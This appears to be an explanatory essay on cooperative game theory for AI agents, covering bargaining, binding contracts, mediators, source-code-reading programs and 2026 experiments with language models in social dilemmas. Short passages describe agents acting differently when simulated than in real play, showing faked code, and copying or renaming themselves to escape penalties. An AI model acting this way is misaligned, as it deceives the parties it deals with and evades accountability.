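# Bargaining, coalition formation and merging among AI agents that can make binding commitments

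## Agents, joint gains and the assumptions behind cooperative game theory

Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of agents can gain by acting together and how they might divide the gain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first full treatment in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and economists use it to study cartels, customs unions and environmental treaties. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state or a piece of software. The theory applies to AI agents, meaning software systems that act with little supervision, when several of them have different goals and something to gain from one another.

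Suppose three companies each hand part of their business to an AI agent. Agent A manages a data centre with idle processors. Agent B manages a large collection of sensor data from factories. Agent C manages a contract for cheap electricity and the batteries to store it. None of them can earn anything extra from its spare resource alone. A and B could train and sell a model that predicts machine failures. A and C could run the idle processors on cheap power and rent them out. B and C could use the sensor data to forecast when factories will need electricity, and sell stored power at the best hours. All three together could do more than any pair.

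The case is invented but plausible. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that groups of advanced AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, though such groups were still relatively rare when they wrote. They expect similar systems in energy management and transport networks. They also list the difficulty of making credible commitments as something that can keep agents from reaching mutual gains.

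A and B could pool their resources through a one-off bargain, a coalition or a merger. In a one-off bargain, A rents its processors to B for a single training run at an agreed price, and neither owes the other anything afterwards. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, describes a coalition as a group whose members agree to choose and carry out a joint course of action, while everyone outside the group goes on choosing independently. A and B would plan together while the agreement lasted, but each would keep its own goal. In a merger, they would hand the processors and the data to a single new agent that replaces them both and pursues a joint goal they have agreed on. They could define this goal by multiplying each agent's measure of success by a weight and adding the results. The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes a design of this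 kind by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in which one learning system serves several parties and their weights shift over time.

Merging, in this sense, combines goals and control over resources. Machine-learning engineers use the word for a different operation, averaging the parameters (also called weights) of neural networks.

### Utility, fallbacks and the prisoner's dilemma

To compare possible deals, game theorists give each agent a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. They assume the agent tries to maximise its expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If an agent assigns 10 to one outcome, 0 to another and 6 to a third, it prefers the third for certain to a coin flip between the first two, because the flip has an expected utility of only 5. This model is an idealisation of people as much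 as of software.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example with two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system and each with $10,000 left to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units of utility, whichever fund spends it. Each fund values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and we assume that neither cares about the other's town. If both give to the climate, $20,000 goes there and each fund gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only Fund 1 gives to the climate, Fund 1 gets 20,000 units and Fund 2 gets 50,000, of which 20,000 come from Fund 1's donation and 30,000 from Fund 2's spending on its own streets.

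| Utilities in thousands (Fund 1, Fund 2) | Fund 2 gives to the climate | Fund 2 cleans its own town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund 1 gives to the climate | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| Fund 1 cleans its own town | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Whatever Fund 2 does, Fund 1 gains 10 by cleaning its own town: it gets 50 instead of 40, or 30 instead of 20. Fund 2 is in the same position. So each cleans its own town and gets 30, although both could have had 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of individually sensible choices leaving everyone worse off. In the general version, the helpful action is called "cooperate" and the selfish one "defect". The usual abstract payoffs, which Conitzer and Oesterheld also give, are 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

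The disagreement point is what each agent gets if there is no agreement, which in the table is 30 each. The surplus is the joint value of an agreement minus the sum of the disagreement payoffs, so an agreement to fund the climate has a surplus of 80 − 60 = 20. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes at which no agent can gain without another losing. Mutual street-cleaning is not on the frontier, because both funds would prefer the 40 each they get from funding the climate. The outcomes where one fund gets 50 and the other gets 20 are on the frontier, even though the fund that gets 20 would reject such an agreement because it can get 30 without one. Being on the frontier is therefore only a weak reason to favor an outcome, since it rules out waste but doesn't determine how the agents divide the gains.

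### What a binding promise changes

Talking would not help the two funds. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the players of a prisoner's dilemma already know everything relevant, so better understanding or communication cannot get them out of it. The funds could promise each other to give to the climate, but each would still do better by breaking its promise.

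A binding commitment is a promise that its maker cannot break later, or would lose by breaking. Dafoe and colleagues call a commitment device "hard" if it removes options and "soft" if it changes the incentives for choosing them. A penalty for failing to give to the climate would be a soft device for the funds. A fund gains 10 (in thousands of units) by not giving, whatever the other fund does, so any penalty above 10 is enough to make it give, and a smaller one would not change its choice.

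One side can bring about cooperation by binding only itself, provided the commitment is conditional. Suppose Fund 1 commits to give to the climate if and only if Fund 2 does the same. This rules out the two outcomes in the table where only one fund gives to the climate. Fund 2 now gets 40 if it gives to the climate and 30 if it cleans its own streets, because Fund 1 will match its choice, so it prefers to give. The commitment works entirely by removing outcomes, without changing either fund's goals or moving any money between them. Fund 2 must be able to trust the commitment, and Fund 1 must be able to make its action depend on what Fund 2 does. For software, legal contracts, special hardware or readable source code might make this possible.

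### Why the theory starts from groups

The analysis of the two funds belongs to non-cooperative game theory. It lists each agent's possible moves and works out what each would do given what the others do. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. He contrasts this approach with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for many players, which analyses the coalitions that players can form.

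Cooperative game theory leaves out individual moves. It assumes that any group can enforce an agreement among its members and starts from what each group could then achieve. The names "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" are misleading. Conitzer and Oesterheld want AI agents to cooperate but mainly use non-cooperative theory, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this is confusing.

Ray defends taking enforcement for granted as a division of labour, although it can seem to assume away the hard part. One can study which agreements people will write without settling why those agreements hold. They may hold because the parties will meet again, because others would punish a breach, or because a court would. There is also a practical reason for the assumption, which Kaneko and Wooders note in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*. A move-by-move model of a complex social interaction may be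 too complicated to analyse, and its results can depend heavily on details of the rules, such as who speaks first.

Ray does not believe that binding agreements are always available, and he argues that even where they are, the outcome can be inefficient. He disagrees with the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that parties with full information and the power to make binding agreements will reach an efficient bargain, one that leaves no joint gain unused. Ray's reason is that even if enforcement is free, the negotiation before the signing is itself a non-cooperative game, which can end with society split into opposed groups and part of the gain lost. For AI agents, enforcement is an open engineering problem, so the results of cooperative game theory are best read as claims about which divisions are possible or stable if these agents can bind themselves.

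The basic quantity in cooperative game theory is the coalition value v(S), the total that the members of group S can secure by acting together. A characteristic function lists this value for every possible group. Traditionally, v(S) is the most that S can guarantee itself no matter what outsiders do, even if they are trying to harm it. Ray illustrates the problem with this definition using two firms that sell the same product. Either firm could flood the market and drive the price down to cost, so the other can guarantee itself only zero profit. But a firm that leaves cartel talks has no reason to expect its rival to wipe out both firms' profits. It should expect ordinary competition, which in his example pays each firm four ninths of a monopolist's profit. A theory that sets the firm's fallback at zero predicts that it would accept almost any offer, which Ray calls absurd.

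Assigning a coalition a single value is easier to justify when outsiders' actions make little difference to the group, as in simple bargaining or in trade among people who each own some goods. In the example of A, B and C, that outsiders make little difference is only an assumption. If C sold its power to a rival of A and B, the value of the pair would depend on what C did, so a single number could not describe it.

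### When agents can pass value to one another

Writing a group's prospects as one total also presupposes transferable utility: agents can pass value to one another one for one, as with money that all of them value linearly. Kaneko and Wooders separate two assumptions that often travel together. One concerns preferences. If x stands for everything about the outcome other than money, and m for the money an agent receives or pays, the agent's utility must have the form

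U(x, m) = u(x) + m.

One assumption is that each agent values some good, such as money, linearly, so an extra dollar is worth the same to it whatever else happens and however many dollars it already has. The second is that the rules allow side payments, which are transfers from one agent to another as part of an agreement. Each agent must also hold enough of the good that it never runs out while paying. Credits for computing time could serve instead of money, if all the agents valued them linearly and had plenty.

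A voting example from Kaneko and Wooders shows how much it matters whether agents are allowed to pay each other. Three voters choose between x and y by majority. Voters 1 and 2 each value x at 10 and y at 0, and voter 3 values x at 0 and y at 15. Without side payments, the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) if x wins and (0, 0, 15) if y wins. With side payments, x has a total value of 20, which the voters can divide however they like. For example, voters 1 and 2 could each pay 5 to voter 3, for a result of (5, 5, 10).

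Kaneko and Wooders argue that adding up utilities does not require judging that one agent's satisfaction counts for as much as another's. If the members of a group choose a plan whose total falls short of v(S), then some other plan has a higher total and, with suitable payments, can make every member better off. So a plan is on the group's Pareto frontier exactly when its total reaches v(S), and the sum is a way to find that frontier. Agents transfer money rather than utility, and each values that money by its own standards.

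On a graph for two agents, the frontier becomes a straight line, because each dollar one agent gives up is a dollar the other gains. The agents can therefore find the plan with the largest total first and then bargain over how to divide it. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* illustrates the gain with 100 tokens that Alice can cash in for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Together they get about $500 million if they split the tokens evenly, and $1 billion if Bob takes them all and pays Alice. Commenters on the post disagreed sharply about how much Alice should get, but none proposed that she cash in tokens herself.

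An AI agent that trades for a profit-seeking company probably comes close to satisfying the assumption of transferable utility, at least for sums that are small relative to the company's budget. The assumption fails if money cannot advance the agent's goal or if the agent has too little money to pay with.

### The three-agent example

Under these assumptions, seven numbers describe A, B and C. Each number is a year's profit, in thousands of dollars, beyond what the companies involved would have earned anyway.

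| Group S | Coalition value v(S) |
| --- | --- |
| A alone, B alone or C alone | 0 each |
| A and B | 90 |
| A and C | 60 |
| B and C | 30 |
| A, B and C | 120 |

The entry v(AB) = 90 means that A and B can make a total of 90 without C's help, to be divided however they agree. If none of the agents reach an agreement, each gets 0, so an agreement among all three has a surplus of 120. But if the three-way talks fail, any two agents can still make a deal without the third. Adding A to B and C raises their total from 30 to 120, a gain of 90. Adding B to A and C gains 60, and adding C to A and B gains 30. A is plainly in the strongest position, but we have not yet shown how strong that position is, or whether 120 is enough to keep every pair from making a separate deal.

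The table is also superadditive, meaning that two groups with no members in common always have at least as much together as they do separately. For example, A and B together have 90 and C alone has 0, while all three together have 120. Many authors build this property into the definition of a game. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, calls it a good assumption in many cases but not in all. It could fail for AI agents if large groups were hard to coordinate.

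For real agents, somebody would have to estimate each group's value. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), which studies agents built on large language models, derives it from the members' capabilities, measured by benchmarks in particular domains. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, suggests running a simulation that replaces every agent outside the group with a default policy and records what the team still earns. Either way, the work grows quickly with the number of agents, because three agents can form 7 groups and twenty can form more than a million. The estimates would also be uncertain, and agents might dispute them to get a better share. A, B and C don't have these problems because all three know and accept the table.

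## How an agreement between AI agents can be made binding

Two AI agents can bind themselves in at least four ways. They can sign a contract that an outsider enforces, hand their decisions to a mediator, let each other read their source code, or make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. A prisoner's dilemma is a good test case for all of these, because a bare promise to cooperate achieves nothing in it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a version with small numbers:

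| Payoffs (Agent 1, Agent 2) | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating costs an agent 1 and adds 2 to the other's payoff, so without a binding agreement both defect and get 1.

### Contracts enforced from outside

A contract, as Tewolde and colleagues define it, is a set of payments between the players that depend on their actions and add up to zero. Suppose the agents agree that anyone who defects pays p to the other. If Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − p by defecting. If Agent 2 defects, Agent 1 gets p by cooperating, because it receives the payment, and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is better in both cases exactly when p is greater than 1. With a payment of 1.5, the game becomes:

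| Payoffs with a payment of 1.5 for defecting | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Both agents now cooperate, and no money changes hands.

To enforce an agreement, somebody has to find out who defected and make the defector pay. A court can do both and can interpret vague terms, but it is slow and would act against the company behind an agent rather than against the software. With escrow, each agent deposits money with a third party in advance, so nobody has to collect from a defector afterwards. A smart contract replaces the third party with a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds the deposits and pays them out when certain conditions are met.

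All three depend on accurate detection. If the enforcer catches a fraction q of defections, a defector's expected payment is qp, so p has to exceed 1/q. If it catches one defection in four, p has to exceed 4, which is more than an agent can earn in the game, so the deposit would have to come from the agent's other resources. If the enforcer also charges a fraction f of cooperators by mistake, the condition becomes (q − f)p > 1. If it cannot distinguish defectors from cooperators at all, q equals f and no payment is large enough.

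Code can enforce an agreement only on the basis of facts it can read. If Agent A rents its processors to Agent B, a smart contract can easily check whether B's payment arrived, but not whether A supplied the full computing power. In a deal to pool data, it can't easily check whether B's factory measurements are genuine. Someone has to report those facts to the program, so the contract is only as reliable as whoever reports them.

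### Why the form of a promise matters

The contract above takes effect when both agents sign it. Each agent could instead make its own promise, such as "I will pay you 1.5 if you cooperate". Two such promises would produce exactly the same payoffs as the contract, but an agent making its own promise will choose terms that suit itself, so the agents may not do as well as they would under the contract.

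In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, published in a journal in 2005), Jackson and Wilkie model players who announce binding offers to pay one another before they play a game. The payments can depend on anything the players later do in the game. The result can be inefficient even though everyone has full information, contracting costs nothing and enforcement is perfect. Some games that have an efficient outcome without these offers no longer have one when the offers are allowed.

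One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two people can each contribute a unit of a public good. Contributing costs 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3.

| Payoffs (Player 1, Player 2) | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Player 1 does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises the other 2.5 for contributing. Both then contribute and get 2. But Player 1 can do better by promising instead to pay 1.1 to Player 2 if only Player 2 contributes, and a penalty of 4 to Player 2 if Player 1 contributes. The penalty makes contributing a bad choice for Player 1, even though Player 2 still offers 2.5 for it. Player 2 can see this, and now gets −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing. So Player 2 contributes alone, and Player 1 gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9.

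Player 2 could do the same to Player 1. Each can get almost 3 this way, whatever the other has promised, but together they can make at most 4. So no pair of promises that leads both to contribute is stable, because at least one player will prefer to change its promise.

Whether unilateral promises can sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. In the game with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, they can, but only if each agent promises exactly 1. To make the other cooperate alone, an agent would have to pay slightly more than 1, leaving it with slightly less than 3 − 1 = 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. If Agent 2 offered 1.5, Agent 1 could cut its own offer to just above 1 and keep the difference. When both promises are exactly 1, each agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Jackson and Wilkie find that some versions of price competition and of sharing a common resource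 allow efficiency, while voluntary contributions to a public good do not. They find the prospects somewhat better with three or more players.

A contract that takes effect only once everyone has accepted it prevents the manoeuvre. If Player 1 rewrites the terms, Player 2 has not accepted them, so there is no deal and Player 1 gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get from the original contract. Jackson and Wilkie cite earlier work by Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet, in which players who must agree unanimously on a binding plan reach an efficient one if they have enough rounds. Where unilateral promises fail, Jackson and Wilkie expect people to create institutions such as limits on permissible side contracts, or arbitration that binds both parties. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain type than players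 who make them simultaneously.

Tewolde and colleagues, who also tested language models with contracts and mediators, prove a general result about both. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own action. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another combination of actions that every player prefers to it, a suitable contract or mediator makes it possible for the players to reach the better payoffs in equilibrium. This isn't guaranteed, because failing to agree can also be an equilibrium. If Agent 2 is not going to sign, Agent 1 gains nothing by signing.

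### Delegating the choice to a mediator

A mediator offers to act on the agents' behalf. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, assume that the mediator reliably follows a plan fixed in advance but cannot force anyone to delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is enough for the mediator to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of the one who delegates if the other does not.

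| Payoffs (Agent 1, Agent 2) | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Agent 1 cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse for Agent 1 than acting alone, and it is better than defecting if Agent 2 also delegates. So an agent can delegate without trusting the other agent. The mediator takes the actions itself, so it doesn't have to transfer money or investigate anything afterwards. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because delegating doesn't help against an agent that defects directly, but neither agent has a good reason to prefer that equilibrium.

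The plan above works only for this game. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a general one. Each agent submits the action it would take by itself and indicates whether it wants to delegate. The mediator then picks the actions that give the delegating agents the highest total payoff without making any of them worse off than under the submitted actions. If both agents submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator moves them from (1, 1) to (2, 2). If both delegate but one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", it has to stay at (0, 3), because any change would hurt the agent that submitted "defect". Both agents therefore do best to submit "defect" and delegate. The result is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group of agents can gain by changing their choices together. With many agents, this is a much harder condition to meet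 than resisting deviations by one agent at a time.

Agents that delegate to a mediator have to give up control of their actions completely. If a trading agent gives the mediator a key to its account but keeps a copy, it can still defect. The agents must also be sure that the mediator follows the plan it has published and that nobody has bribed its operator. A mediator that only chooses actions cannot compensate anyone. If lending its processors lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 5, A is better off keeping them unless B pays for them, so this deal needs a contract.

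### Programs that read one another's source code

Software might be able to do without a third party. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this set-up in 2004 and used the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

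The simplest cooperative program, versions of which go back at least to the 1980s, compares the other program's text with its own. If the two are identical, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. When Alice and Bob both submit this program, each gets 2. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and Alice gets at most 1. So neither can gain by changing programs, even though they play only once and nobody punishes anyone afterwards.

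Conitzer and Oesterheld call this solution fragile, because the programs' texts have to match exactly. Two programs that behave identically but differ in a single comment would defect against each other. Charitable funds with different causes would probably have different code for good reasons.

A more flexible program would predict what the other will do and respond to that. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program called ϵGroundedFairBot that avoids this problem. It cooperates outright with a probability of 1%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both cooperate.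 The chain is about 100 programs long on average.

To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob submits ϵGroundedFairBot and Alice submits a program that cooperates against it with probability x. Bob's program cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99x. Alice gets 1, plus 2 times that probability, minus x for the cost of her own cooperation, which comes to

1.02 + 0.98x.

A program that always defects therefore gets Alice 1.02, and one that always cooperates gets her 2. She cannot do better than 2, which is also what she gets by submitting ϵGroundedFairBot. The two programs don't have to share any code. But the argument depends on Alice's program behaving the same way in the simulation as in the real game. If it can distinguish the two, for example by checking whether its payments reach a real bank, it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

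Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too. These programs can also cooperate when their code differs, but only if the code allows such proofs.

### Conditional commitments and the folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives a general account of commitments that depend on one another. Such commitments can easily contradict each other. If two shops advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in a prisoner's dilemma commits to match the other's action, and the other commits to do the opposite of what the first does, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

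Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment device, rather than on the action it produces. A device can be an advertisement, a program or a human representative. Each device must specify exactly one action for every device the other player might choose.

Their example for the prisoner's dilemma is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, hire a flexible lawyer, or go without one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and is aggressive otherwise. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, for the same reason that delegating to the mediator is never worse, and two flexible lawyers cooperate. Each spouse has a separate lawyer, so they don't have to agree on a mediator whom both trust, but each lawyer has to know what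 type the other is.

Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for every two-player game with finitely many actions. For each game, a single set of commitment devices lets the players reach, as a Nash equilibrium, any pair of payoffs that they could produce by some joint plan and that gives each player at least its min-max payoff. The joint plan may include a shared lottery, and a player's min-max payoff is the most it can get when the other player is trying to hold it down. The commitments are voluntary, because each player can still play the original game without one. Game theorists have long known a similar theorem for games that players repeat indefinitely, but commitment devices make the same range of payoffs possible in a single round.

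The shared lottery matters in games where only one agent at a time can get its best outcome. Suppose two agents can each fight for a prize worth 10 or give it up. If one fights and the other gives up, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give up, neither gets anything. If the agents randomise separately, they sometimes both fight and sometimes both give up. When both fight with the same probability, the best choice is 5/8, which gives each an average of 3⅛. If a shared coin flip decides who fights, each gets an average of 5. Tennenholtz's original theorem covered only separate randomisation, so it did not include this outcome.

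In the proof, each agent submits a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the lotteries match, the agents add their two numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum, which determines the lottery's outcome. Suppose Agent 1 fights alone and gets the prize if that part is at most 0.5. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3, so Agent 1 gets the prize. Neither agent can rig the draw, because the result is random if either number is. If the lotteries don't match, both agents use their fallback actions. If an agent's partner would fall back on fighting, the agent gets at most 2 without a match, so it does better to submit the matching lottery and get 5 on average.

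The agents have to choose their numbers without seeing each other's. For a simple coin flip, Kalai and colleagues suggest a cryptographic method in which each agent publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly work out which, but the agent can later show how many primes it used by revealing the factors.

The theorem shows which agreements commitment makes possible, but it doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibria include (2, 2), (1, 1) and (2.5, 1). The last comes from a lottery in which both agents cooperate half the time and only Agent 2 cooperates the other half. Agent 1 would like to commit first to that lottery, and Agent 2 to its mirror image. Kalai and colleagues think that ordinary, non-binding talk would often be enough for the parties to settle on the same contract. But *Safe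 Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives an example in which two states leave a dispute to brilliant strategists, who may still fail to settle on the same equilibrium and end up at war. In *Commitment Design*, a draft marked as preliminary, Xiong (2018) claims that a suitably designed commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome. Such a protocol would prevent waste, but not disputes over the split.

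The players in this theorem also know each other's payoffs. Real agents may not know how much the other side values a deal, and may have reasons to hide how much they value it themselves. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that let agents reveal private information only if certain conditions hold, and gives conditions under which this leads to efficient outcomes without a mediator.

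### Whether AI agents can commit more credibly than people

An AI agent's code can be shown to others, unlike a person's intentions. Donors might demand that a fund publish the code of the AI that manages it. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that several people might use copies of the same agent, which would make the exact-match test more practical than it sounds. Programmers can also add restrictions in small steps, with each side checking the other's last change before making its next one. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to disarmament and warn that a safe sequence of steps does not always exist.

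There are two main objections to relying on readable code. First, the code an agent shows may not be the code that controls its actions, and a more capable agent would presumably be better at faking it. Second, today's most capable agents are large neural networks, and nobody can reliably predict their behaviour by reading their parameters.

The opacity of neural networks rules out most proofs about what an agent will do, but checking whether two networks are identical or running a simulation doesn't require understanding them. The comparison would have to include the agents' instructions and memory, since the same network can behave very differently with different instructions. Agents could also put the commitment in a short, readable program outside the network. If that program controls the payments and follows the contract whatever the network outputs, the other side only has to inspect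 the program.

Faked code is harder to deal with, because every method that relies on reading an agent's code fails if the agent shows code it isn't running. Special hardware can certify which program it is running, but both sides have to trust its manufacturer and know that no other system can act in the agent's place. Two agents could instead build a joint successor while both watch, so that neither has to trust what the other shows of its existing code.

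Two agents can both want a reliable way to verify commitments while each has a private interest in cheating it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. So it seems too quick to conclude, as optimists do, that capable agents will find such a method because both lose if they cannot make deals. It is also unclear whether greater capability helps an agent checking a commitment more than an agent faking one. A commitment that the other side cannot see may have no effect, although the economists whom Kalai and colleagues cite disagree about this.

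Copying can also weaken commitments. A person who breaks a contract can be sued later, but an agent could move its money and a copy of itself elsewhere, leaving the original with nothing to lose. A copy that can operate under a new name might also escape the original's bad reputation. Deposits largely solve this problem, because an agent that disappears still forfeits its deposit. Escrow with a checkable condition therefore looks more dependable than a promise backed by an agent's code or reputation when strangers can copy, rename or modify the agent.

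## Tests of binding contracts with AI agents

Researchers first tested binding contracts on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract before a game starts, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In one of their test games, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents all eat apples instead of cleaning. A contract lets one agent offer another some of its reward for each polluted square the other cleans, and both can end up with more reward.

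Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can fully observe the game and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats reaches the highest possible total payoff. But the agent that proposes the contract keeps the whole gain. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, the best total is 4, and the other agent gets 1 without a contract. The proposer can therefore offer terms that give the other agent 1 and itself 3. In experiments, their training method did about as well as, or better than, a single controller running all the agents, even in complex games.

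These agents could not break a contract, because the contract changed the reward they were trained to maximise. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied broken agreements in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make joint plans with rivals who may betray them. Agents that could agree on joint plans outperformed agents that could not, but they were vulnerable to agents that broke those agreements. The agents that broke agreements lost most of their advantage when others tended to punish them for it.

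Two larger experiments from 2026 use language models, which can write the contract terms themselves. In both, the experimenters told each agent to care only about its own score, gave it the exact payoffs and supplied the enforcement. The experiments therefore test whether models can find, sign and use a good agreement when enforcement is provided, but they don't test the problems of detection and faked code described above. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and several are small. Newer ones might negotiate better or exploit each other more.

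### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. They paired every model with every other and with itself, and used four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma above. The others were:

- **Public goods.** Three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
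- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Both would like to settle at 5, but undercutting drives them down to 2.
- **Trust.** One player decides whether to invest more in the other's business, while the other decides whether to share the returns. With investment and sharing, each gets 10. The second player can get 20 by keeping everything, which leaves the investor with 0. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

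Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the five newer models defected in nearly every game, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time. The prompts called the actions "A0" and "A1" and never named the games, but one printed response from Gemini still identified a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs.

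To make a contract, each agent proposes a number of points for each action. If the number is positive, a player who takes that action collects that many points from the others, and if it is negative, the player gives that many to them. All the agents then see the proposals and mark each one they approve of. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decides whether to sign, and the contract takes effect only if all of them do. Finally, they play the game, and each can still defect and take the penalty. Tewolde and colleagues included the vote because agents facing several similar contracts at once might have trouble settling on the same one.

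The agents chose mediators by the same kind of vote. Each proposal specified what the mediator would play for the agents that delegated, depending on how many did. Tewolde and colleagues also tested two mechanisms without binding commitments, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each agent saw its new partner's record. A fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners.

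The table below shows the average payoffs on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | not measured |
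| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Contracts had the highest average, largely because the other mechanisms worked poorly in the public goods game, which had a third player. Repetition did better than contracts in the trust game. Reputation did surprisingly badly, and the fuller record made it worse. When partners changed, the models even cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

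The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and the more successful ones gain share over 1,000 steps. The models don't change. Without a mechanism, selection removes the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and the average falls from 7 to 2. With contracts, mediators or repetition, selection favours models that cooperate when doing so benefits them, and the population achieves nearly all the possible gain. Contracts therefore have a clear advantage over mediators only in the original mixed population, where GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The right action under a signed contract was easier to work out.

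The models were fairly good at drafting contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. The trust game was harder. Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time, but the other models' succeeded only 50–67% of the time. One likely reason is that the contract has to change the incentives by more. In the prisoner's dilemma, it only has to make cooperating 1 point more attractive relative to defecting, while in the trust game it has to offset the 10 points the second player gains by keeping the returns. The voting stage made poor drafts less harmful, because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

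Some models gained much more than the averages suggest, and others much less. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning got 114 under contracts and Claude got 56. A score above 100 is possible because contracts move points between players. In the public goods game, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. That estimate is very uncertain, since each combination of models played only three times, but it suggests that an agent can lose by signing a contract that others then exploit. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that mostly disappeared once selection had reduced the number of defectors.

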